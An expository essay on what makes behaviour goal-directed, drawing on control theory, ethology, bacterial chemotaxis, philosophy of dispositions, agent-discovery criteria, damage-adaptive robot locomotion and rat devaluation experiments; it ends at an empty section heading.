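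Here $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the most that open-loop control could remove with the same set of actions. For each bit of information it gathers about the system, a closed-loop controller can remove at most one more bit of entropy than the best open-loop control could. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, calls closed-loop controllers "sighted" and open-loop controllers "blind".

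Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a two-state system like the switch. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller removes no uncertainty, since flipping a switch in an unknown position leaves it in an unknown position. A controller with a sensor flips the switch only when it is on, so the switch always ends up off, and one bit of measurement removes one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, it supplies about 0.53 bits, and the controller removes that much entropy.

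Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a longer proof that also explains the result. In outline:

1. A measurement narrows the range of states that the system may be in. On average, this lowers the uncertainty by $I(X;C)$.
2. Once the controller has chosen an action, that action affects every state in the narrowed range in the same way, as an open-loop action would.
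3. The action therefore removes at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ more. This maximum has to cover every possible starting distribution, because an action may work better on the narrowed range than on the original one.
4. Someone who does not know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain about the result, so the total reduction cannot exceed the sum of the two amounts.

The first term matters in the heated room. If the starting temperature is unknown, the script shrinks the range of possible temperatures to 0.9 of its width at each step, which removes about 0.15 bits of uncertainty without any measurement. Simple feedback shrinks the range to 0.4 of its width, which removes about 1.32 bits. The thermometer must supply at least the difference, about 1.17 bits, to narrow the range that much in one step. A fall in uncertainty is therefore not evidence of feedback by itself,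 since some of it may come from the way the room loses heat.

In some systems, a script cannot reduce uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a simple equation whose successive values vary chaotically. The map has a point where the value would stay constant, but any small departure from that point grows. Near the point, every adjustment their controller can make spreads neighbouring values further apart, so an adjustment chosen without a measurement can only add uncertainty. A feedback controller switched on at step 50 held the value close to the point. When they switched it off at step 150, the instability returned at once.

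The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a controller may still use its information badly. A thermostat wired backwards, for example, receives the same readings as a working one. Entropy also does not depend on the target, so by this measure a room that always ends up at 12 °C is as well controlled as one that always ends up at 20 °C. Touchette and Lloyd therefore treat the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control rather than the whole of it.

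The inequality also covers only one action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit. It is weak because it leaves out what earlier measurements contribute to the current action. Analysing a running thermostat requires a theory of information per unit of time, which is the subject of *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026).

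### The goose and the missing egg

In the room example, one thermometer either works or does not. An animal has many senses and moves in several directions at once, so feedback may govern one part of a movement and not another. In *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), the ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen separated two such parts. A taxis is a movement that a stimulus steers. When an egg rolls out of the nest, the goose stretches out her neck, places the underside of her bill behind the egg and pulls it back towards her.

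Lorenz (1978), in *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung*, reports that when the experimenters snatched an egg away from a goose as she pulled it toward her nest, her neck carried on to the nest without it. She finished by feebly rolling the eggs already there. Normally her bill also makes small sideways movements that keep the egg balanced. Film showed that these were completely absent once the egg was gone.

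Two further trials showed what causes the sideways movements. When the experimenters laid a bundle of reeds at an angle to deflect the egg, the goose followed the egg with her bill and tried to get round it to correct its course. When they gave her a small cube, which sat steadily on the bill, she pulled it in without sideways movements. The movements are therefore a response to the object slipping to one side, not just to its presence on the bill. Lorenz attributes them to touch.

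By Powers's test, the egg's sideways position is a controlled variable. The goose opposes disturbances to it, and the corrections stop when the egg is removed and the goose can no longer feel it. The pull towards the nest fails the same test because it continues after the egg is gone. The force of the pull also hardly adapts. The goose fails to move an object that is only slightly too heavy, although Lorenz reports that a goose's neck is strong enough to drag a tablecloth off a table with a full teapot on it.

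Cziko, in *The Emergence of Instinct*, objects that an identical movement could not retrieve eggs from different distances and over uneven ground. This is a sound objection to the idea that the whole retrieval is a fixed pattern, but Lorenz's account already includes sideways corrections. The objection is stronger when applied to the pull alone. Taking away the egg shows only that the pull does not need feedback from the egg. The goose can still see the nest and feel the position of her neck, and either sense might determine how far she pulls. To rule them out, the experimenters would have had to disturb each one separately.

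"Script" and "feedback" therefore describe a particular channel, such as the one from the touch of the egg to the sideways movement of the bill, rather than the goose or the whole retrieval. Which term applies also depends on the time span, as with a snake that misses and strikes again. If a goose finished a pull without the egg and then reached for it again, she would be using sight to correct her behaviour between pulls, even though the egg had no influence during a pull.

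### Bacteria that turn at random

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows the other combination, feedback with chance. It swims in fairly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it pointing in a largely random direction. It cannot steer towards food, but it senses whether the concentration of certain nutrients has been rising or falling over the last few seconds, and it tends to delay the next tumble while the concentration is rising. Runs towards higher concentrations therefore last longer. This movement along a chemical gradient is called chemotaxis.

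A simplified case shows how the drift arises. Suppose a bacterium can swim only up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres per second, and that each tumble lasts 0.1 seconds and is equally likely to leave it facing either way. Runs up the gradient last 1.2 seconds and runs down it last 1 second. On average, two runs take the bacterium 24 micrometres up and 20 down, a gain of 4 micrometres in 2.4 seconds including the tumbles. It therefore drifts towards the food at about 1.7 micrometres per second, a twelfth of its swimming speed.

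The direction a bacterium takes after a tumble doesn't depend on where the food is. Feedback affects only how long it runs. If the nutrient is evenly spread, the bacterium keeps running and tumbling but no longer drifts in any one direction. If an experimenter suddenly raises the concentration everywhere, runs become longer for a while in every direction, including those that don't lead to more food. This is good evidence that the bacterium responds to changes in concentration over time and does not detect the direction of the food.

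The wheeled device that picks a new direction every second lacks only this link between results and run length. If it drove for longer whenever the signal from its charging dock was getting stronger, it would drift towards the dock while still choosing every direction at random. By the feedback criterion, its approach to the dock would be goal-directed, although no single turn would be. An observer might have to watch for a long time to notice the drift. In the simplified bacterial case, the drift takes about 120 runs, or nearly two and a half minutes, to match the typical random spread, so a ten-second film would look like chance.

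## Persistence and plasticity

Feedback explains how a thermostat and a swimming bacterium recover from disturbances. Another tradition defines goal-directed behaviour by the recovery itself, whatever mechanism produces it, using two features of behaviour. Tugby defines a system as *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. A system is *persistent* with respect to an outcome if, within some range of internal or external disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for that outcome.

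In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) trace the marks of goal-directedness to three writers. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) required a goal-directed system to be flexible, changing its behaviour in relation to its target. R. B. Braithwaite (1953) proposed that the distinguishing mark was plasticity, meaning movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel used both marks and also required the system to be organised so that when a deviation changes some parts, other parts respond in a way that corrects the deviation. He set out this "system-property" view in a 1961 book and returned to it in lectures in 1977. On this view, goal-directedness depends on how the system is organised now, so a machine that came together by accident could be goal-directed.

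Neither persistence nor plasticity requires an error signal, so a system can show them without meeting the feedback criterion, or meet that criterion without showing them. A heater that sets its output from an outdoor thermometer is persistent with respect to cold weather, although it runs open-loop. A light-seeking machine that overshoots its lamp by more on every swing has feedback but isn't persistent, because it never gets back on course.

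Persistence and plasticity also differ from the biologist Ernst Mayr's 1974 requirement that an internal program control the behaviour. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports Nagel's counterexample of the knee-jerk reflex, which a program may control but which lacks persistence.

### The marble and the pendulum

A marble in a bowl shows both persistence and plasticity. It rolls back to the bottom if pushed away, and it ends up there wherever it is released. A pendulum damped by friction also comes back to rest at its lowest point after a gust of wind. Many systems that settle into a steady state meet both criteria, although hardly anyone would call them goal-directed. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem.

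One response is to accept that systems such as a marble returning to the bottom of a bowl are goal-directed. Nagel rejects this because the term would then cover "well nigh all processes" and distinguish nothing. Another response is to say that a system is goal-directed only if people take an interest in the state it maintains. Bedau objects that organisms nobody has discovered still have goals, and that caring whether the marble returns to the bottom does not give it a goal.

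Nagel's own answer was a condition on variables. In a goal-directed system, the governing variables must be independent: within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment. A pendulum fails this test. If its bob has mass $m$ and hangs at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force

$$F = mg\sin\theta$$

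where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 degrees, only one force is possible. A thermostat passes, because no law of nature ties the boiler to the room's temperature. If someone cuts the wire between them, the boiler can be on or off at any temperature.

It is hard to specify which variables must be independent. Bedau points out that if any two will do, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band meets the criterion, because the air temperature alters the band's length and does not depend on gravity. Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of each other admits the regulation of water in a mammal's blood, where the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, but it also admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds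 only to the concentration of water in the blood. The restoring forces cannot be independent of the disturbing forces either, because successful regulation makes the two match.

Nagel later made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. When unhitched from the engine, the arms can take any angle at any engine speed. Bedau replies that smashing the bowl also ends the match between the push on a marble and its return. Reshaping the bowl makes the same point and may be a fairer comparison, since a smashed bowl no longer pushes the marble back at all, while an unhitched governor still has working arms. A steeper bowl pushes the marble back harder from the same distance, so the restoring force depends on the particular bowl's structure as well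 as on the law of gravity.

Finally, Bedau considers the proposal that the link between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. His counterexample is a pendulum in a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers an electromagnet below the bob, and the length of the pendulum's rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These causal connections are very indirect, but Bedau sees no reason to call the pendulum goal-directed. The example is also a problem for Heylighen and Joslyn's requirement of active intervention. Without gravity, only the powered magnet returns the bob to its resting place, so the apparatus meets the requirement if the magnet counts as part of it.

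In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel leaves open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis. He notes that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed.

Bedau thinks the marble's behaviour is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl does not benefit anything. If the same marble and bowl formed part of an animal's organ of balance, they would belong to a goal-directed system, although the marble would roll exactly as before. This explains why adding magnets and rubber bands does not make the marble's behaviour goal-directed. But suppose a robot left running in an abandoned warehouse stacks boxes and picks up every one that falls. Its work benefits nobody, so on Bedau's proposal its behaviour is not goal-directed, even though it corrects every slip. His condition seems better suited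 to deciding whose goal a machine serves than to deciding whether its behaviour is directed at an end.

### Lee and McShea's measures

Lee and McShea put the search for a definition on hold and measure how strongly a system shows each mark. Their persistence score is

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of moves, $G$ is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and $R$ is the probability that a random move from the same place would do so. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means that every move leads closer. On an open line, $R$ is 1/2. Boundaries can change $R$. For example, if only one of the three possible moves from a point at the edge of a grid leads closer, $R$ is 1/3.

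For plasticity, they plot the length of each path to the goal against the distance at which it started, taking the median length for each starting distance. If the best-fitting line has slope $S$, the plasticity score is

$$Q = \frac{1}{S}$$

Something that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and scores 1. If every extra centimetre of starting distance adds 4 centimetres to the path, the score is 0.25.

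Lee and McShea applied the measures to *E. coli* and to one person. The bacteria swam in a narrow channel containing a steady gradient of a chemical that attracts them. The analysis used their positions along the channel every half second and divided the channel into bands, with band 0 to 100 at the end where the chemical was most concentrated. The person had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a 17 by 9 grid. The source was in a new place in each of the 40 runs.

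| System and location | Moves towards the goal | $R$ | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, band 500 to 600 | 13,748 of 26,303 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Bacteria, band 1000 to 1022 | 3,045 of 5,263 | 0.50 | 0.157 |
| Person, 3 to 4 grid units from the source | 85 of 120 | 0.44 | 0.478 |
| Person, 8 to 9 units away | 19 of 38 | 0.45 | 0.088 |
| Person, 13 to 14 units away | 4 of 10 | 0.52 | −0.241 |
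| Person, 16 to 17 units away | 2 of 2 | 0.50 | 1.000 |

Through most of the channel, the bacteria scored between about 0.03 and 0.05. Lee and McShea attribute the higher score at the far end to sampling, because bacteria swimming away from the attractant there were more likely to drop out of the data. The person scored between 0.39 and 0.48 within four units of the source, roughly the distance at which the heat became noticeable. Most scores farther away were lower but still positive, probably because the person avoided the edges of the plate and covered new ground. A positive score therefore indicates a bias towards the goal but does not show that the goal caused it. The extreme values beyond 12 units come from very few moves.

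For plasticity, the bacteria scored 0.71 with one finish line and 0.50 with another farther up the gradient. The person scored 0.18. Only bacteria that reached the line during the recording counted, so those that started farther away had to take a fairly direct route to be included. Lee and McShea acknowledge this selection and doubt that it distorts the slope, but it seems likely to raise the score. The person's score is biased downward because it compares straight-line distances with steps along a grid. A source three squares across and four up is 5 units away but takes at least 7 steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher could score below 1.

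Lee and McShea treat a degree of goal-directedness as a pair of scores for a particular system pursuing a given goal in a given environment. They set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed, and they draw few conclusions from comparing bacteria with a person because the two tasks were so different. They consider the measures better suited to comparing similar systems, such as successive generations of floor-sweeping robots.

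One score can also be high while the other is low. Someone who zigzags towards a goal, gaining a little with almost every step, has high persistence but low plasticity. Someone who mostly makes small random movements but occasionally heads straight for the goal has low persistence and high plasticity.

The persistence score does not separate a bacterium from a pendulum. Suppose friction shrinks a pendulum's swing by a fifth each time the bob crosses from one side to the other. For small swings, its displacement follows $e^{-\gamma t}\cos\omega t$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the swing dies away and $\omega$ how fast the bob swings. The damping makes each inward swing last slightly longer than the outward swing that follows, so the fraction of time the bob spends moving towards its resting point is

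$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\gamma}{\omega} \approx 0.523$$

With $R = 0.5$, this gives a persistence of 0.045, the same as for the bacteria in the middle of their channel, so the score cannot settle the equilibrium problem. This is not an error in the method, because Lee and McShea designed the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

A script can score even higher, because the formula counts moves towards the goal whether or not anything has disturbed the system. An arm replaying a straight path from tray to fixture would have a persistence of 1, though it would have no plasticity score because it always starts from the same place. To detect persistence in Nagel's sense, the data must include runs in which something pushes the arm off its path.

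### Field theory and a robot following a beacon

McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, proposes an explanation for why some systems have both persistence and plasticity. A goal-directed thing moves within a larger structure, which he calls a field, that directs it and stays stable while it moves. For a bacterium, the field is the nutrient gradient, and for a sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched, it is the Earth's magnetic field. If a current carries the turtle off course, the turtle is still inside the field and can use it to find the way again.

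McShea accepts that a marble in a bowl is slightly goal-directed, and takes this as a reason to think of goal-directedness as a continuum. He rejects Nagel's attempt to exclude the marble, arguing that a governor obeys the laws of nature as much as a marble does. He also says that field theory doesn't differ from the feedback account on how a homing torpedo works. The feedback account describes the loop through the torpedo's sensors, controller and rudder, while field theory emphasises the sound that surrounds the torpedo wherever it goes.

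Suppose the wheeled device from the earlier examples now has a receiver and steers towards a radio beacon on its charging dock. It reaches the dock from anywhere in the room and turns back towards it after a push. When someone switches the beacon off, the device can do neither, although its circuits are intact. So far this is what field theory predicts.

If someone swaps two wires so that the robot drives away from the beacon, its behaviour has a different end, although the field has not changed. McShea allows for this because he holds that a field's effect depends on the thing inside it. His example is a restaurant's neon sign, which draws people to the restaurant and moths to the sign but keeps coyotes away. The field provides information about where the dock is, but the robot's wiring determines whether it approaches the dock or moves away, so the field alone cannot determine the robot's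 goal.

Another robot might store the dock's position in memory and use gyroscopes and accelerometers to track its own movements. It could return to its course after a push even with the beacon off, although its position estimate would drift and it would miss a dock that someone had moved. McShea makes the empirical claim that all the goal-directed systems he knows of have a guiding field and that the alternatives are impractical. His example of an alternative is a car with every turn of the wheel programmed in advance, which would fail after the slightest error. The robot with gyroscopes is much less fragile than the car, at least over short distances, so it is a partial counterexample.

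### What the system would have done

A system can be persistent and plastic even if nothing disturbs it on a particular occasion, because both marks concern what it *would* do. Tugby argues that attempts to define goal-directedness in this way run into the same trouble as attempts to define dispositions, which are properties such as fragility. On the simplest definition, a thing is fragile if it would break when struck. On the corresponding definition, the cat's crouching at the mousehole is directed at catching a mouse if the cat would pursue and catch a mouse that appeared.

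Both definitions fail when the test itself removes the property. C. B. Martin's example is a live electrical wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant anything touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow on contact. Similarly, the cat's owner might offer it salmon just as the mouse appears, and it would lose interest in the mouse. For dispositions, the philosopher David Lewis proposed considering only cases where the thing keeps the relevant internal properties long enough to respond.

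Lewis's repair does not help when the interference comes from outside. Boron rods can prevent a chain reaction in a pile of uranium without altering the uranium's disposition to produce one. Similarly, strange shadows might make a bird of prey miss every time, although it is still trying to kill. The right result can also occur for the wrong reason. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but the noise of striking it might annoy someone nearby so much that they tear it apart. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that does not make cream the goal of its crouching.

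Adding "provided that nothing gets in the way" to the definition does not solve the problem, because nobody can list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition requires only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is true of anything.

Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a power, a real property that explains what a system would do but is distinct from the fact that it would do it. A system could then have a goal it never reaches. However, this gives an observer no new way to find out which goal the system has. Tugby adds that it is unclear whether a power can be directed at something impossible.

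The best reply for the counterfactual approach comes from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, who hold that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Applied to goals, this means the salmon is no longer a counterexample, because usually no salmon is offered when a mouse emerges from its hole. It does not solve the problem of the cream, which the cat would also pursue in most cases. "Suitable" also needs a value, and Tugby notes that Barbara Vetter has raised a further worry about triviality. For a machine, an engineer can specify the value. The claim that a robot arm gets the can into the bin in at least 90 of 100 trials, with pushes of up to 10 newtons, is not trivial and could turn out to be false. It applies only to the tested range, but the definition of persistence already includes a range.

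### Mistakes and markers

The bird that always misses is still trying to kill, so its misses count as failures. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) make the possibility of failure central to goal-directedness. They argue that goal-directed actions are subject to standards of correctness, such as starting and stopping at the right time. Actions can violate these standards because they usually start or stop in response to a *marker*, which indicates the relevant object or event, rather than to the object or event itself.

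Blood clotting is their main example. Its goal is to prevent dangerous blood loss after an injury, but platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, have no receptors for injuries. They respond to a marker, a short, repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. Markers can also end an action. Nutrients take hours to reach the body's tissues, so an animal that ate until they arrived would overeat badly. A stretched stomach is one of the markers that make it stop sooner.

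Hill and colleagues define a marker as something distinct from the object or event it indicates. It can be a feature of that object or a separate thing that systematically occurs with it, and the organism must be able to use it to achieve its goal. Two kinds of mistake are therefore possible. In one, the marker occurs without what it normally indicates. The collagen sequence on a fatty plaque, for example, can start a clot that blocks the artery where there is no injury. In the other, the injury is real, but the platelets respond to a variant of the sequence that is not an accurate marker for it.

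Hill and colleagues also use markers to criticise field theory. The worm *C. elegans* approaches some harmful bacteria because they smell like food, but it can learn from experience to avoid that smell. Its response to the marker then changes even though the bacteria around it have not.

A thermostat beside a hot lamp seems to fit the pattern. The lamp warms the thermometer to 21 °C while the rest of the room is at 17 °C, so the boiler stays off. The temperature at the thermometer normally indicates the temperature of the room, but the lamp breaks that link, much as a plaque breaks the link between the collagen sequence and injury.

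Strictly by the definition, the thermostat does not make a mistake, because Hill and colleagues define markers only for organisms, their parts and groups of them. Extending the definition to machines would require a substitute for the organism's need to survive, which is what makes a clot in an uninjured artery a mistake. Leaving the boiler off is correct if the thermostat's goal is to keep its thermometer at 20 °C. It is a mistake if the goal is to keep the room at 20 °C, but the reason for choosing that goal is that the householder wants a warm room. Similarly, a marble that lodges in a dent halfway down the bowl has stopped too early only if the bottom was already its goal.

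There would be firmer grounds for saying that a thermostat had made a mistake if it could check its own readings. Young zebra finches can compare their performance with an internal standard. Hill and colleagues describe how the birds practise a song thousands of times, and how certain neurons in their brains become more active when an attempt comes closer to the father's song. A thermostat with five thermometers around the room could similarly compare their readings and disregard one that was far above the rest. If that thermometer was beside a lamp, its reading would be wrong by a standard that the thermostat itself applies, although a designer would still have chosen that standard.

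## Adapting when actions have different effects

A goose, a bacterium and a thermostat can all correct for disturbances as long as their actions have their usual effects. A stricter criterion is whether a system would adapt if those effects changed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper also proposes testing for this adaptation to tell whether a system is trying to influence something or just happens to affect it.

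The idea behind the definition is that an agent acts for reasons. A firm chooses a price because it expects that price to bring the most profit, and it would choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though no other object could block the pipe better. Its fit is an accident, because the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, and water would flow past it.

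### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability $p = 0.75$ it ends up in the square it chose, and otherwise it slips into the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

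$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

The second term covers the trials in which the mouse slips to the left and the cheese is there. Going left gives the remaining 0.3, so the mouse does better by going right. Changing the probabilities can reverse this:

| $p$ (mouse goes where it chose) | $q$ (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
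| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the third row, the cheese is still usually on the right, but the ice now usually carries the mouse to the side it did not choose. A mouse trying to reach the cheese should therefore start going left. In the last row, both probabilities have changed, so going right is best again.

The mouse can adapt only if it can find out about the change. Suppose it has learned to go right, and an experimenter moves the cheese to the left for a single trial. The mouse goes right and probably misses the cheese. This is not evidence that the mouse lacks a goal, because it could not have known that this trial was different. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left in nine trials out of ten from then on, the mouse can learn from its failures and change sides. Kenton and colleagues call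 the first kind of change an intervention on an object-level variable, here the outcome of one trial. The second is an intervention on a mechanism, the rule that produces such outcomes across trials. Their criterion covers only interventions on mechanisms, and they measure the response after learning has levelled off.

The same method can distinguish an end from the means to it. A mouse that changes sides when the ice changes might care about the cheese or about being in a particular square. The experimenter can test this by giving out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Another test makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. Its choices then can't help it reach the cheese, so if they still follow the cheese's usual location, something other than their consequences must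 be driving them.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds to each change with the best available policy. Real animals and machines rarely do, so a failure to adapt may mean only that the system learns slowly or that the experimenter gave it too little information.

### A heater that cools

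The heated room is a harder case. Its feedback controller uses the rule $u = 1 + 0.5\,(20 - T)$, and it is 10 °C outside. If the heater loses half its strength, the script $u = 1$ lets the room fall to 15 °C, whereas the feedback rule holds it at about 18.6 °C. The rule has not changed, but its output grows with the error, which makes up for much of the lost strength.

Now suppose a fault reverses the heater, so that it cools the room by $u$ degrees per step:

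$$T_{\text{next}} = T + 0.1\,(10 - T) - u$$

At 20 °C the room loses 1 degree to the outside and the heater cools it by another, and it falls to 18 °C. The error is now 2 degrees, so the controller doubles its output and the room falls to 15.2 °C. The next step takes it to about 11.3 °C. Each fall is 1.4 times the one before, until the unit reaches its limit. Negative feedback has become positive feedback, because the controller still raises its output when the room gets colder, and that output now cools the room.

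Kenton and colleagues use the example of a heater that cools the room to argue that a thermostat is not an agent. They add that the thermostat's designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known that heaters cooled rooms. The thermostat together with the design process that produced it is therefore an agent by their definition.

A designer could move some of this adaptation into the device. If the unit is a heat pump, which can heat or cool the room, the controller could reverse the sign of its output whenever the error has grown for two steps in a row. After the fault, the room falls to 18 and then 15.2 °C, the controller reverses, and the temperature recovers to 18.1 and then 19.2 °C. But the error also grows for two steps in a row if the outside temperature drops to 0 °C while the pump is working properly. The controller would then reverse at 18.6 °C and start cooling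 a room that was already too cold. To distinguish a fault from a cold spell, the controller needs information about its own effect on the room, which it could get by varying its output slightly and checking whether the temperature follows.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that if an agent keeps its regret low across a large enough set of changes to its environment, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is the amount by which the agent's performance falls short of the best possible policy's. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model. However, the proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not alter the environment that determines its success, such as labelling images. A thermostat changes the temperature it is judged by, so the theorem does not apply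 to it. The proof also shows only that an observer could work out the model from the agent's choices, not that a part of the agent stores it.

### Robots with damaged limbs

Kenton and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent because training in a different environment would usually produce a different policy. They generally don't count the learned policy as one, because its internal numbers stop changing when training ends. Suppose someone miswires the can-sorting arm so that a command to close the gripper opens it. A frozen policy trained without this fault will probably keep dropping cans, while further training on the miswired arm could produce a policy that sends the opposite command.

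The words "in general" allow for policies with memory. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one such policy at the robotics company Skild AI and tested it on bodies it had never controlled. They trained it in simulation on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy receives no description of the robot, so it has to infer what its commands do from a record of its recent observations, which can go back many seconds and includes earlier falls. They did not retrain or tune it for the physical robots.

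In a test similar to the reversed heater, the experimenters used software to lock the wheels of a four-legged robot while it was rolling, so that commands to turn them had no effect. The robot switched to walking. When the experimenters unlocked the wheels, it went back to rolling, which takes less energy. In another test they locked a knee. The robot tipped forward, then shifted its weight back onto the other three legs and walked after 2 to 3 seconds, although the training set contained no three-legged robots. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped on the spot for 7 to 8 seconds before moving forward with large swings of the thigh. In a test with a two-legged robot without ankle motors, the robot fell on the first trial but walked stably on the third, with the record of its failures still in memory.

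Liu and colleagues present these physical tests as demonstrations and give no success rates for them. In more systematic simulations, they tested the policy on ten robot models absent from training, in 1,000 environments each, and scored each robot's progress towards a random goal on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy averaged 0.96, or 0.98 if it first had five seconds to adapt. Policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. A GRU, a different type of network with memory, had the same training but averaged only 0.37, so having a memory is not enough to perform well on unfamiliar robots.

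Whether this policy passes the criterion depends on what counts as the policy. The network is a fixed function from a history of observations to an action. If the policy is that whole function, locking the wheels changes its input but not the policy. The policy could also be defined as the way the robot responds to its present situation, given what is in its memory. In that case the policy does change when the wheels lock, and the new way of moving suits the new circumstances. This second reading seems closer to the mouse, whose brain may also follow fixed rules of learning while its choices change from trial to trial. Some controllers with memory still fail under this reading. The heater's integral term accumulates past errors, but when the heater is reversed, this only makes it cool the room harder.

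A robot can also appear to adapt to a fault because it was trained for that fault in advance. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes a policy trained to keep a robot walking when a motor loses power and its joint swings freely, with physical tests on Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses separate expert policies for different failures, up to the loss of both hind legs, when the robot has to drag its body. Training prepared these responses, much as a designer might fit a thermostat with a switch for reversed heaters. Such responses are weaker evidence that the policy itself adapts than recovery from a fault outside its training would be.

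In *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025), the adaptation happens outside the robot's controller. After a six-legged robot lost one or two legs, a search algorithm looked for a new gait in simulation, and the experimenters ran the best result on the real machine. The robot could again walk roughly straight, although it veered more than the simulation predicted. The robot and the search algorithm together meet the criterion, but the gait produced by the search does not necessarily meet it by itself.

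### When the outcome loses its value

Animal psychologists had been running tests of this kind long before 2022. They distinguish goal-directed actions from habits, which a stimulus sets off regardless of the consequences. *The three principles of action* describes two ways to tell them apart in a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. One is outcome devaluation, which makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. The other changes the contingency, the relationship between pressing and food, so that pressing stops the food from arriving. In either case, the rat will stop pressing if its behaviour is goal-directed and continue if it is a habit.

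In a 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then fed the rats pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards. When the rats could press again, they pressed less than rats that had not come to associate the pellets with illness. The lever delivered no pellets during this test, so the rats could not have learned to press less by tasting a pellet and disliking it. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned about the food.

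A later experiment, *Stimulus control of habits*, had the opposite result. Rats learned which of two levers to press for food pellets in response to each signal. Lithium chloride, which causes nausea, then put one group off the pellets, while the other group received harmless salt. In a test without pellets, both groups still favoured the correct lever and pressed it about equally often. The first group pressed less than the second only when presses earned pellets again. The rats could do the task, but how much they wanted the food did not affect their pressing until they received it again.

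Their pressing was a habit by the psychologists' criterion. The animals might still pass the test in *Discovering Agents*, which lets a system learn from repeated trials before anyone judges whether it has adapted. The psychological criterion is stricter in this respect, because it requires an animal to change its behaviour before experiencing the new consequences of its action.

A simple thermostat responds to something like devaluation but fails the contingency test. Turning the dial down from 20 to 15 °C is the closest equivalent to devaluing a warm room, and the boiler switches off at the next reading. But if the boiler stops producing heat, or starts to cool the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* requires a goal-directed agent to show knowledge of what its actions cause and to regulate its behaviour by an internal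 representation of the goal. The dial setting might count as the representation, although a householder sets it, whereas a rat's own illness changes how much it values food. Nothing in a simple thermostat carries information about whether the boiler heats the room.

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson describe the two requirements in terms of belief and desire. An action is goal-directed if there is evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome and wants that outcome. *GOALIATH*, which sets out a rival theory of goal-directed behaviour, objects that these definitions involve unnecessary theory. The objection applies less to the tests themselves, because an experimenter can count lever presses without deciding whether a rat has beliefs.

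### Competent but inflexible systems

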